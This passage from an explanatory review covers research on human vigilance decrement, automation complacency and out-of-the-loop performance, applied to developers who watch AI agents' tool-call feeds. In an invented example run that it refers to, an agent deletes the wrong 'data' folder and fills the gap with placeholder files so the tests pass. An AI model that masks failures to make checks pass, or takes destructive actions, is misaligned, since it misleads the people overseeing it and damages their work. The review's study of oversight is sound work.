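In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) take nearly the opposite view to Hancock's. They argue that biology may set a ceiling on sustained attention that training, better displays and motivation can't reliably raise. They particularly criticise the resource-control account, arguing that decades of field and laboratory results would look different if better mental strategies could offset the decrement.

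Sensitivity to what we see rises and falls in rhythms that aren't fully under voluntary control. In a sample of 10,000 people, even those at the best-performing ages got worse during the task. Experienced meditators, who train their attention deliberately, eventually decline too. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the decrement substantially but don't eliminate it. Lifeguards' detection can start to fall within five minutes, and experience only lessens the decline.

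Sharpe and colleagues also cite a scoping review, which Sharpe co-wrote, that found deterioration within 5 to 15 minutes across several occupations. The effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, often exceeded 0.70. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. This overstates the result, because partial eta squared leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other causes, usually including stable differences between people. It can be high even when the decline is small, if everyone declines by a similar amount.

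The rest of the evidence shows that attention fluctuates and that nobody is immune to decline, but it doesn't establish a ceiling. To show one, an experiment would have to give people very good reasons to keep watching and find that they still failed at about the same point. Sharpe and colleagues accept most of this. They call the ceiling an open empirical question and grant that motivation has a real but modest effect. Their advice to design jobs that don't need long watches would be sensible even if the limit turned out to be flexible.

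### The price of attention

Even a watcher with unlimited capacity might lack the motivation to pay attention. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues on how giving AI systems too much authority can reduce people's motivation to check things for themselves.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the pay needed to keep people checking rises steeply as AI errors become rarer. A firm might then rationally delay adopting a better AI, use it without human checks and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged.

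Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat this result as a special case of a more general theorem, with these assumptions:

- The AI gets a task wrong with probability p, and the worker knows p.
- The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the firm can't see. Effort costs her c(e), and each extra bit costs at least as much as the last.
- If the AI is wrong, she catches the error with probability q(e). Extra effort helps less and less.
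- Her pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, and it can't be negative.
- She cares only about pay and effort.

Bastani and Cachon's own model may differ in its details, but a simple version shows where the paradox comes from. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses it, so it is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the firm pays R for each correct answer, her expected payoff is:

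R[1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e)

She adds effort until the next bit costs as much as it earns, which happens when R × p × q′(e) = c′(e). The required payment is therefore:

R = c′(e) / [p × q′(e)]

Halving the error rate doubles the payment, because p is in the denominator. Yin and colleagues illustrate their model with q(e) = e and c(e) = ½e², which makes R equal to e/p. The table uses these functions for a worker who is meant to catch 80 percent of errors.

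| AI error rate | Payment per correct answer | Cost of the effort to the worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 1 in 480 | 384 | 0.32 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.32 |

The payment grows from the first row to the last, even though checking gets no harder. It grows because a worker who does nothing is nearly always right, so she earns nearly as much as a careful colleague.

This result depends heavily on the rule that pay can't be negative. Without that rule, at an error rate of 1 in 480, a fine of 384 for each wrong answer would motivate the worker just as well. She would pay it only about once in 2,400 answers, or 0.16 per answer on average. But few people would take a job with a fine 1,200 times as large as the effort of a single check. The 1/p growth also applies only to linear pay schemes and workers who don't mind risk. For any scheme based on accuracy, Yin and colleagues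 prove only that the minimum payment grows without limit, possibly as slowly as the logarithm of 1/p. They show that a firm can avoid the problem by planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them, because the worker's reward then depends on how often the firm plants errors.

A developer watching her own agent has no employer to pay her for vigilance, but she faces much the same trade-off. With the same two functions, if L is her loss from an uncaught error, her optimal effort is p × L, up to a maximum of 1. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable and the possible damage stays the same, her optimal effort falls to a tenth of what it was.

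This model does not include time on watch. It can explain why someone pays little attention from the first minute, but it explains a *decline* only if she gradually lowers her estimate of p. Her estimate may also be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explores this possibility by modelling workers who misjudge how capable the AI is.

### What each theory predicts for a tool-call feed

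Most of these theories predate AI agents, so the predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms they propose. A "richer" feed shows more detail and variety, and each entry predicts whether the watcher would catch more errors.

| Explanation | Richer feed | Shorter watch | Higher stakes | Permission to do other work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depleted resources | Hurts, unless errors become easier to see | Helps | Helps for a while, but may tire her sooner | Hurts if the work needs the same resources |
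| Mindlessness | Helps if it breaks the routine | Helps | Helps if something keeps reminding her of them | May help by keeping her alert |
| Weakening control | Helps if it is interesting, hurts if it is only longer | Helps | Helps | Makes little difference if it replaces daydreaming, hurts if it takes more attention |
| Opportunity cost | Helps only if reading becomes more worthwhile | Helps little by itself | Helps | Hurts |
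| Biological limit | Makes little difference | Helps | Makes little difference | Hurts, except as a real break |

Shortening the watch is the safest change, since no theory predicts that it would hurt. For the same reason, an experiment that varied only the length of the watch would do little to show which theory is right.

Varying the stakes can test whether detection falls because of opportunity cost or a biological limit. Researchers could plant errors in a feed, vary the reward for catching them, and check whether the reward changes how fast detection falls as well as how high it starts. The $18 experiment suggests that the prospect of a large loss can slow the fall, which is evidence against a strict biological limit, at least over ten minutes. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people and AI performed better together when bonuses targeted the cases where human judgement should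 add the most, but the bonuses also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks.

Depletion and mindlessness theories make conflicting predictions about a richer feed. A fair test would show watchers the same run at two levels of detail, with the wrong folder name equally easy to spot in both. Otherwise, watchers might do better with the richer feed just because it makes the error easier to see. The theories also make conflicting predictions about the effect of other work, which researchers could test by giving some watchers a light sorting task alongside the feed.

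Another experiment could separate tiredness from what the watcher has learned about the agent. After seeing no errors from one agent for half an hour, she would switch, without a rest, to a new agent with no track record. She should go on missing errors at about the same rate if she is tired, but start reading properly again if she had relaxed because the old agent seemed reliable.

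## Experiments on monitoring automation and recovering from its failures

The display in a vigilance experiment only shows signals, but an automatic system also does a job. Its track record affects how closely people check it, and when it fails, they may have to do the job themselves.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described both problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control. She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer automates everything he knows how to automate and leaves the rest to people. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

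Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new target level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may control the plant like an inexperienced operator. If the readings look odd after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their own correction. They also take over when something is already wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

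The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by controlling the plant and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

An operator must know what the plant is doing now as well as how it works in general. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time, and so acts on very little information.

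Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm must therefore do the basic monitoring, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

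The last step of Bainbridge's argument is the most relevant to AI agents. A firm installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people do, then asks a person to check that it makes them correctly. The person can't follow every decision in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable overall. If the firm installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why this person's judgement should settle the matter. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

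The paper draws on scattered studies, and some parts of its argument are stronger than others. Its half-hour limit on attention goes beyond the laboratory evidence, which shows a modest average decline. Fading fine motor skills matter little to someone who takes over by typing. The need to know the current state applies almost unchanged to people supervising agents, since a developer who interrupts a run at minute 31 has to work out what the previous 371 calls did.

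Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for a growing fault until it is too large to control. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. The agent in the invented run does something similar to camouflage when it fills the gap in "data" with placeholder files and the tests pass.

Bainbridge says that a plant should shut down automatically when shutdown is simple and cheap, and that the hard cases are systems such as an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to stabilise. Developers have an advantage here, because most agent runs can stop at any point without crashing anything. The difficult part is repairing what the agent has already done.

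Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) raise her worry again in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They warn that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee human oversight, because opaque and changing agents weaken the operator's understanding and leave less time to intervene. They reviewed 240 testing practices but did not assess how well people can supervise such agents, partly because that requires human-factors methods outside the review's scope. The experiments below used such methods on older machines.

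### Missing the failures of a steady system

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions, but the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

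In the first of two experiments, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either about 87 percent or about 56 percent. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every 10 minutes. Participants with the alternating routine caught roughly four fifths of the malfunctions it missed, compared with roughly a third for those with a constant routine. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

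We can use these rounded figures to estimate how many malfunctions got past both the routine and the person.

| Routine | Missed by the routine | Missed by the person, of those | Missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, 87% reliable | 13% | About two thirds | About 9% |
| Alternating, 72% reliable on average | 28% | About one fifth | About 6% |

The less reliable routine may have produced the safer combination, because people watched it more closely. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the one-third figure for the constant groups combined also holds for the more reliable routine alone.

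Too much trust in the constant routine is a poor explanation for this, because the constant groups included people whose routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Perhaps a constant routine lets people settle into a fixed habit of looking, while an alternating one makes them keep reconsidering. Or people with the alternating routine may have noticed that it had become worse, which reminded them to check it.

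The effect depended on participants having other work to do. In the second experiment, they had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. People missed failures when steering and fuel management also needed their attention, not because the failures were hard to see.

Even the good routine in this study failed about twice every 10 minutes, far more often than the agent in the invented run. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) compared three groups in 30-minute sessions with only one failure, which came in either the first or the last 10 minutes. One group did the whole flight simulation, a second only monitored the engine in that simulation, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

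| Group | Early and late failures compared |
| --- | --- |
| All the flight tasks at once | More people caught an early failure than a late one |
| Engine monitoring only | People caught early and late failures about equally well |
| Simple vigilance task | More people caught an early failure than a late one |

People doing all the flight tasks also caught the single failure less often than people working without automation caught engine malfunctions. People can therefore miss a failure without first having learned to ignore a long series of them. But a design like this gives only one hit or miss per person, so it is much less precise than an ordinary vigilance experiment.

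The middle group only watched a fairly complicated display, and their performance held up for half an hour. This is hard to explain by depleted resources, because monitoring an engine should drain at least as much as a simple visual task. It fits better with the idea that dull displays cause attention to fade. A developer who only reads the feed may resemble this group, while one who also answers email resembles the group that was flying. The second kind of developer is probably much more common, because people delegate work so that they can do something else.

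#### Were they complacent?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to leave each of them unwatched part of the time, even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To call her complacent, researchers would have to show that she checked the automation less often than she should have.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. They recorded which readings each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis, and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. People checked too little to verify the aid's advice. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be those who had checked least, although many who checked too little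 avoided the error.

This measures checking directly, so it is better evidence of complacency than a detection rate. It doesn't entirely answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, since verifying every diagnosis from a reliable aid might take more effort than it is worth. The same objection would apply to a study that recorded which entries in a tool-call feed a developer opened.

### Recovering after the failure

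Slides by SA Technologies, engineer Mica Endsley's firm, divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that the system has failed and working out its state.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how people recover when automation fails. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task. Some had help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice, while a comparison group worked without it throughout. The system then failed, and the participants who had been using it had to decide on their own.

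The other participants had different levels of automation. The right-hand column shows the nearest equivalent in an agent run.

| Level | Who decides | Nearest equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | The person, without help | Writing the code herself |
| Decision support | The person, after a recommendation | Asking a chatbot and then typing the command herself |
| Consensual | The system, if the person agrees | Approval prompts |
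| Monitored | The system, unless the person vetoes | Auto-approve with a live feed |
| Full automation | The system alone | A run that nobody can interrupt |

After the automation failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions than people who had worked by hand. They also had lower situation awareness, and the loss was smaller when people kept more control over the decisions. The researchers measured situation awareness with questions about the facts of the task (level 1) and about what those facts meant for the person's goals (level 2). The automated groups did about as well as the manual group on level 1 questions but worse on level 2 questions.

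Tiredness or inattention would have lowered both scores, because people who had stopped looking at the screen should not have known what it showed. These participants had perceived the information but hadn't worked out what it implied.

#### Passive processing

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from using information to reach a decision (active processing) to taking in information that someone or something else has already used (passive processing).

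Suppose the developer clears out the temporary folder by hand. To choose the right one, she has to compare "data" with "data_tmp", remember which one her scripts read from, and consider what would stop working without it. By the time she types the command, she has connected the folder names with the purpose of the project. If she watches the agent do it instead, she can read in the feed that it is removing "data" without making any of those connections. A minute later, she could correctly say which folder the agent removed, but she would still have to work out what will break.

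Research on memory is consistent with these findings. Slamecka and Graf found in 1978 that people remember words better when they produce them from a clue than when they only read them. Bainbridge had made a related point about plant operators, who keep in mind their predictions and decisions more than the readings behind them. A monitor who makes no decisions has fewer such conclusions to remember.

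However, the experiment varied who made the decisions, and the researchers inferred that passive processing best explained the results. A direct test would have kept the automation the same and varied only how much people thought about the information, for example by having some of them predict each recommendation before they saw it.

If the explanation is right, a person can read every line of a feed and still be out of the loop. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, accordingly treat passive information processing as a separate form of out-of-the-loop performance, alongside supervisory control and monitoring. One possible solution, mentioned in their title, is to automate only part of the task. Another is to return the whole task to the person now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects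 of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that this kind of adaptive allocation improved monitoring.

#### Which part of the task matters

After Endsley and Kiris varied the level of control as a whole, Endsley and Kaber tried to find out which part of a task a person needs to keep. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they divided the work into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people worked through simulation trials at different levels of automation, and the automation failed several times.

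Automating the last function, carrying out the choice, helped performance most while the automation worked, but it was also what hurt recovery when the automation failed. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, which doesn't fit easily with the simple view that people lose their understanding when they stop making decisions. Perhaps people in these groups had more attention left for the situation because they no longer had to weigh the options. The task was also quite different from choosing a route, so the two experiments don't strictly contradict each other.

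In this experiment, carrying out the task mattered most for recovery, and an agent takes over that part. Someone who plans the work with an agent and then lets it run the commands makes some of the decisions but does none of the execution. These results suggest that she might understand the task well and still be poorly prepared to continue it by hand. However, the experimental task needed quick physical control, so a developer with minutes to spare may not be affected in the same way. Pilots and drivers, who can have only seconds to take over, work in conditions closer to those of the experiment.

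### Supervising several vehicles

The studies described above used short sessions and one automated task. Experiments on supervising several unmanned vehicles are more like an afternoon of real work and show how performance changes over hours.

Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019) had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The students had two image tasks and several smaller duties. The easier image task was to count green diamonds among other shapes, and the harder one was to check whether the automation had correctly marked enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones. For each image, the automation recommended an answer, and the student had to confirm or change it within 20 or 30 seconds. The recommendations were right 86.7 percent of the time for half of the students and 60 percent for the others.

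This is much like answering approval prompts, because the software determined when participants had to respond. Accuracy on the tank task still fell. The table gives the change from the first 15 minutes in standard deviations. By convention, a change of 0.8 or more is large.

| Minutes | 86.7% reliable automation | 60% reliable automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
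| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

With the less reliable automation, students maintained their performance for about 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered completely at the end. The researchers suggest that the decline began later than in most laboratory vigilance tasks because the light workload used up mental resources slowly. The late recovery probably came from motivation, since the students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Accuracy in the diamond task fluctuated in the first hour but mostly returned to its starting level in the second.

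Part of this pattern may come from a few hard images, which could lower the score for a whole 15-minute block because each block contained only seven to nine images of each kind. The large drop at 15 to 30 minutes with the better automation, followed by a full recovery, looks more like an effect of the images than a change in attention. The later decline is easier to believe because it appears in both groups and lasts for more than one block, but the exact shape of the curve is not very reliable.

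In the tank task, the students accepted fewer of the automation's recommendations as time went on, even when it was usually right. The researchers had predicted that tired people would accept more recommendations to save effort. At first the students relied on the automation more than its accuracy justified, and by the end they relied on it less. One possible reason for the decline is that judging a recommendation feels like an extra task, so a tired person ignores the recommendation and guesses. The students also let more images expire unanswered after the first 45 minutes.

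Time on watch and complacency can have opposite effects on how much people rely on automation. In the 1993 flight simulation, people came to check a steady system too little, while the drone supervisors became less willing to use one. Both groups did worse. A designer who assumed that fatigue always makes people accept what the automation suggests would have misdiagnosed the drone supervisors.

#### Four hours with almost nothing to do

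In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues reduced the workload much further and extended the session to four hours. According to *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control* (2010), the master's thesis on the experiment, 30 people each supervised four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The software planned the routes and prompted the supervisor to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Only one target appeared each hour.

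Three people at a time sat together in a mock control room with food, magazines, and a second screen with internet access. The best performer could win a $250 gift card. Cameras recorded whether each person was attending to the interface, dividing attention between it and something else, or ignoring it.

The mission required people to be busy for an average of 1.87 percent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours, but they were busy for 11.4 percent, or about 27 minutes. People who are supposed to watch apparently look for something to do, and some of what these participants found was part of the job, such as asking for extra plans and creating extra search tasks. They were about equally busy however often the software prompted them.

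Directed attention fell over the session, and people spent almost half of the time distracted. Reaction times to system-generated events "generally decreased", according to the article, so people seem to have answered prompts faster while paying less attention. Practice could explain this, and so could the prompts themselves, since noticing a blinking button doesn't take much vigilance. Reaction times to such prompts are weak evidence of whether a distracted person would notice a silent failure.

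Distraction also predicted performance less well than one might expect. The top performer was attentive for most of the session. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of it but finished only 1 percent behind, because he turned back to the task often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. This is plausible for their task because a target stayed available for a long time and finding it a minute late made little difference. In the invented run, a developer who looked at the feed for 10 seconds every 2 minutes would probably miss the 5 seconds before the deletion, but she could catch the placeholder files soon after the agent started creating them. Five top performers out of 30 people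 are also too few to show that switching caused their success. They may just have been good enough at the task to switch attention without doing worse.

### Does more automation always make recovery worse?

The experiments above differ in almost every detail, so finding a general rule requires comparing many of them. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more of the work at any stage, and when it handles later stages, such as choosing an action, instead of only gathering or analysing information.

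As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after the automation failed got worse. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A program that only highlights suspicious files is still analysing information, while an agent that chooses and runs its own commands both selects actions and carries them out.

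If the rule holds, designers face a tradeoff, because the features that make a system valuable when it works normally also make its failures harder to handle. But a pattern across 18 experiments need not appear in every one. Many such studies also use students who have just learned an artificial task, so they have no deeper knowledge to fall back on if they lose track of the simulation.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator but didn't find it. They questioned whether the rule applies outside simple laboratory tasks.

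In a reply titled *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that an experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, the rule that people lose more when automation fails if it helped them more in normal operation. If changing the degree of automation (DOA) made no difference in normal operation, there was no reason to expect a larger loss in a failure, so the experiment couldn't show that the trade-off was absent.

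The reply is logically fair, but if researchers can vary automation in a realistic control room and see no clear effect either way, the rule is a poor guide to what will happen there. Studies with professional crews are also usually small, so they can easily miss a real effect.

The operators' experience may explain much of the disagreement. Licensed operators have spent years learning how their plant behaves and regularly rehearse failures in simulators, which is what Bainbridge recommended for people who rarely take over. They might still understand what the plant is doing under automation that would confuse a student. By the same reasoning, a developer supervising an agent in code she wrote should recover from its failures better than one who has let agents write most of the code.

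*The benefits and costs of low and high degree of automation* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2020) suggests that even students don't always perform worse when automation fails. The students tracked the position and behaviour of other vessels in a submarine simulation. Low automation gathered and analysed information, and high automation also recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either disappeared or started to give wrong advice.

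High automation improved performance and lowered workload, as the rule predicts. But it reduced situation awareness no more than low automation, and students could return to manual control when they knew that either kind was no longer available. They also coped when the high automation gave wrong advice. Low automation reduced situation awareness compared with no automation, even though it was on the safer side of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues had identified.

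The high automation in this study only recommended decisions, so the students still had to act on each one. That is more like approving an agent's proposals than watching it carry them out. Endsley and Kaber had found that people recovered less well from failures when they no longer carried out the choice themselves, so the evidence for a trade-off is stronger for an agent that acts by itself than for one that waits for a person to act. However, this evidence comes mainly from short experiments with people who had little experience of the task.

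## Studies of pilots and drivers, and accident investigations

Airline pilots are a good test of whether experience protects people against vigilance decrement and out-of-the-loop performance, because many have spent thousands of hours supervising automation. Drivers have years of practice driving, but most have never trained to supervise a car that drives for them.

At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in without being prompted. At Level 3, the driver can do something else until the car issues a *takeover request*, an alert to resume control. A developer watching an agent's live feed is roughly in the position of a Level 2 driver, while one who walks away until the agent asks a question is closer to a Level 3 driver.

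### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Automation is supposed to free a pilot's attention for planning ahead. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, checked this by asking 18 airline pilots what they were thinking about as they flew a Boeing 747 simulator towards New York's Kennedy airport. The pilots had to cross two points on the route at set altitudes. They could let the flight computer plan the descent, or plan it themselves and give the autopilot one instruction at a time.

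Every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether their current thought was about the task at hand, a broader aspect of the flight, or something unrelated. This gave 144 answers.

| Situation | Task at hand | Wider flight matters | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot plans the descent (24 answers) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Computer plans the descent (120) | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing an altitude or speed target (28) | 50% | 43% | 7% |
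| Meeting the target (116) | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation (43) | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off (101) | 24% | 52% | 25% |

Pilots thought more about the wider flight when they used the extra automation, as its designers had promised. It did not make their minds wander more. Mind-wandering was about three times as common when the descent was going well as when it was going badly, and it almost disappeared while a pilot was pressing buttons.

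The comparison between levels of automation is weak, because pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 answers came from the lower one. The finding that pilots' minds wandered more when things were going well is easier to believe. If it carries over to agents, developers' minds will wander most during runs that seem to be going fine, including those that are failing silently. Casner and Schooler expected more mind wandering on long, real flights than in their short, demanding simulation, where pilots knew they were being assessed.

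### Missed callouts

In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines flight were so absorbed in a landing-gear light with a burned-out bulb that they didn't notice their aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by giving one of the two pilots the formal job of monitoring, which includes calling out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude.

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, measured how reliably pilots make these callouts. They put 16 working 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in the monitoring seat of a simulator for three stretches of about 16 minutes. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or about one in four. Only one pilot made all nine callouts.

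The pilots did no worse on the third callout of a stretch than on the first, but the experiment was too small to show whether this contradicts the laboratory research. With 47 or 48 callouts at each point, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points by a simple calculation, so the experiment could easily have missed a decline of 10 points, which is what Teichner found in laboratory tasks.

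The pilots also could seldom monitor without interruption. In 22 percent of the experimenter's checks, they were talking to someone or operating equipment. They made 82 percent of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42 percent when another duty coincided. They didn't seem to schedule their other duties around callouts, perhaps because a question from air traffic control can't always wait.

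Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 36 percent of checks. During the arrival phase, a callout was pending in about 69 percent of checks. Pilots who reported an unrelated thought soon after a callout was due had made the callout 68 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for pilots who were thinking about the flight. In the approach phase, which had more gaps between callouts, the relation reversed. Pilots made 92 percent of callouts (12 of 13) before unrelated thoughts and 70 percent before thoughts about the flight. Casner and Schooler think the pilots saved their daydreams for gaps when they could, but daydreamed even when there were none. The reversal is based on few callouts, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

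Unrelated thoughts didn't become more common over a stretch either, and were at least as common at the start, before the aircraft had begun to descend. This fits the opportunity cost account of attention, because an experienced pilot already knows how rarely they are needed, while laboratory participants have to learn this during the task. It suggests that an experienced agent user might stop reading in the first minute of a run.

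At the highest level of automation, the pilot in charge of flying and the pilot in charge of monitoring had nearly the same job, which was to watch the automation. Yet pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 21 percent of checks when they were in charge of flying and 41 percent when they were monitoring. Feeling responsible for the outcome may hold attention better than a formal duty to watch. If so, a developer watching her own agent would stay attentive more easily than an employee whose job is to watch other people's agents.

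Making a callout is easier than finding an agent's mistake in one respect, because the pilot knows exactly what to look for and roughly when. Callouts are also an imperfect measure of attention, since a pilot who missed one may have seen the altitude and forgotten to say it. The one-in-four figure is therefore good evidence that experts fail at routine monitoring duties, but we can't infer from it how often they would overlook a real fault.

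### Which flying skills last

The same 16 pilots also flew with parts of the automation switched off. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used these flights in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* to find out which skills pilots keep after years of supervising automation.

The pilots mostly kept their skill at the controls. Only 2 of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, turned off. Without these aids, the pilots were rusty but made few serious errors.

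Keeping track of the flight was harder. The researchers took away the flight computer, so the pilots had to follow a paper chart and set up each leg of the route themselves. Only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error that mattered. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

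All but one of the pilots tuned the navigation equipment correctly, so they still knew how to work it. They made mistakes when they had to shift their attention from one step, work out where they were, and decide what came next, which a flight computer normally does for them.

Next, the researchers secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument failures and made three instruments fail, one at a time.

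| Failed instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% flew slowly enough to set off a stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each failure, but many still let it affect the flight. When the altimeter was faulty, all five pilots who didn't check the correct one elsewhere in the cockpit strayed from their altitude. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their regular training did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

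Pilots whose minds wandered more also performed worse. Unrelated thoughts correlated at 0.56 with navigation errors and at 0.76 with the number of stall warnings during the airspeed failure. The researchers' explanation is that pilots keep practising navigation only if they follow along in their heads while the computer navigates. A correlation among 16 people can't establish this. Pilots who were weaker at navigation to begin with might also find it harder to stay interested.

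The experiment had no comparison group of equally experienced pilots who had never used automation, so it can't show how much skill the pilots lost by using it. The pattern agrees with a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who retested pilots after four months without flying and found that they had kept their control skills well but had become worse at procedures and mental calculations.

Bainbridge worried that both kinds of skill would fade, and the kind that faded here is the one a developer needs to take over from an agent. But that loss takes months or years, so it can't explain why someone struggles to take over after a single 40-minute run.

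### Watching the road in an automated car

Drivers' vigilance declines over a single session. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards that the car might not detect. Participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and they rated the watching as demanding and stressful.

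*Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a news article on the experiment, reports that the 22 young adults detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the start. With that decline, someone who first caught 90 of 100 hazards would later catch 63, and their misses would rise from 10 to 37. A follow-up with 60 drivers found a smaller drop in accuracy, between 7 and 21 percent over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *Warning: automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019).

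These experiments put the classic vigilance task in a car, so it isn't surprising that performance declined over time. They can't show that automation caused the decline unless people driving by hand decline less. An experiment on public roads later made that comparison, using several production cars with Level 2 automation. Drivers' responses to a separate detection task got worse over eight successive periods, and they worsened more with the automation on than when people drove themselves. Responses also differed between cars and were slowest in a Volvo.

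A separate detection task measures how alert a driver is, not whether she would see a child run into the road. *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016) tested hazard detection more directly. Participants looked away to do visual tasks of different lengths, then looked up at a road scene and pressed a button if they saw a hazard. The time spent looking away didn't affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how fast they reacted. The researchers concluded that an imminent danger straight ahead captures attention automatically, without requiring a wider understanding of the situation.

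This is reassuring about obvious dangers, and the developer in the invented run would probably react just as well to a screen full of red text. But a wrong folder name doesn't grab attention, and it is alarming only to someone who knows what the folder contains.

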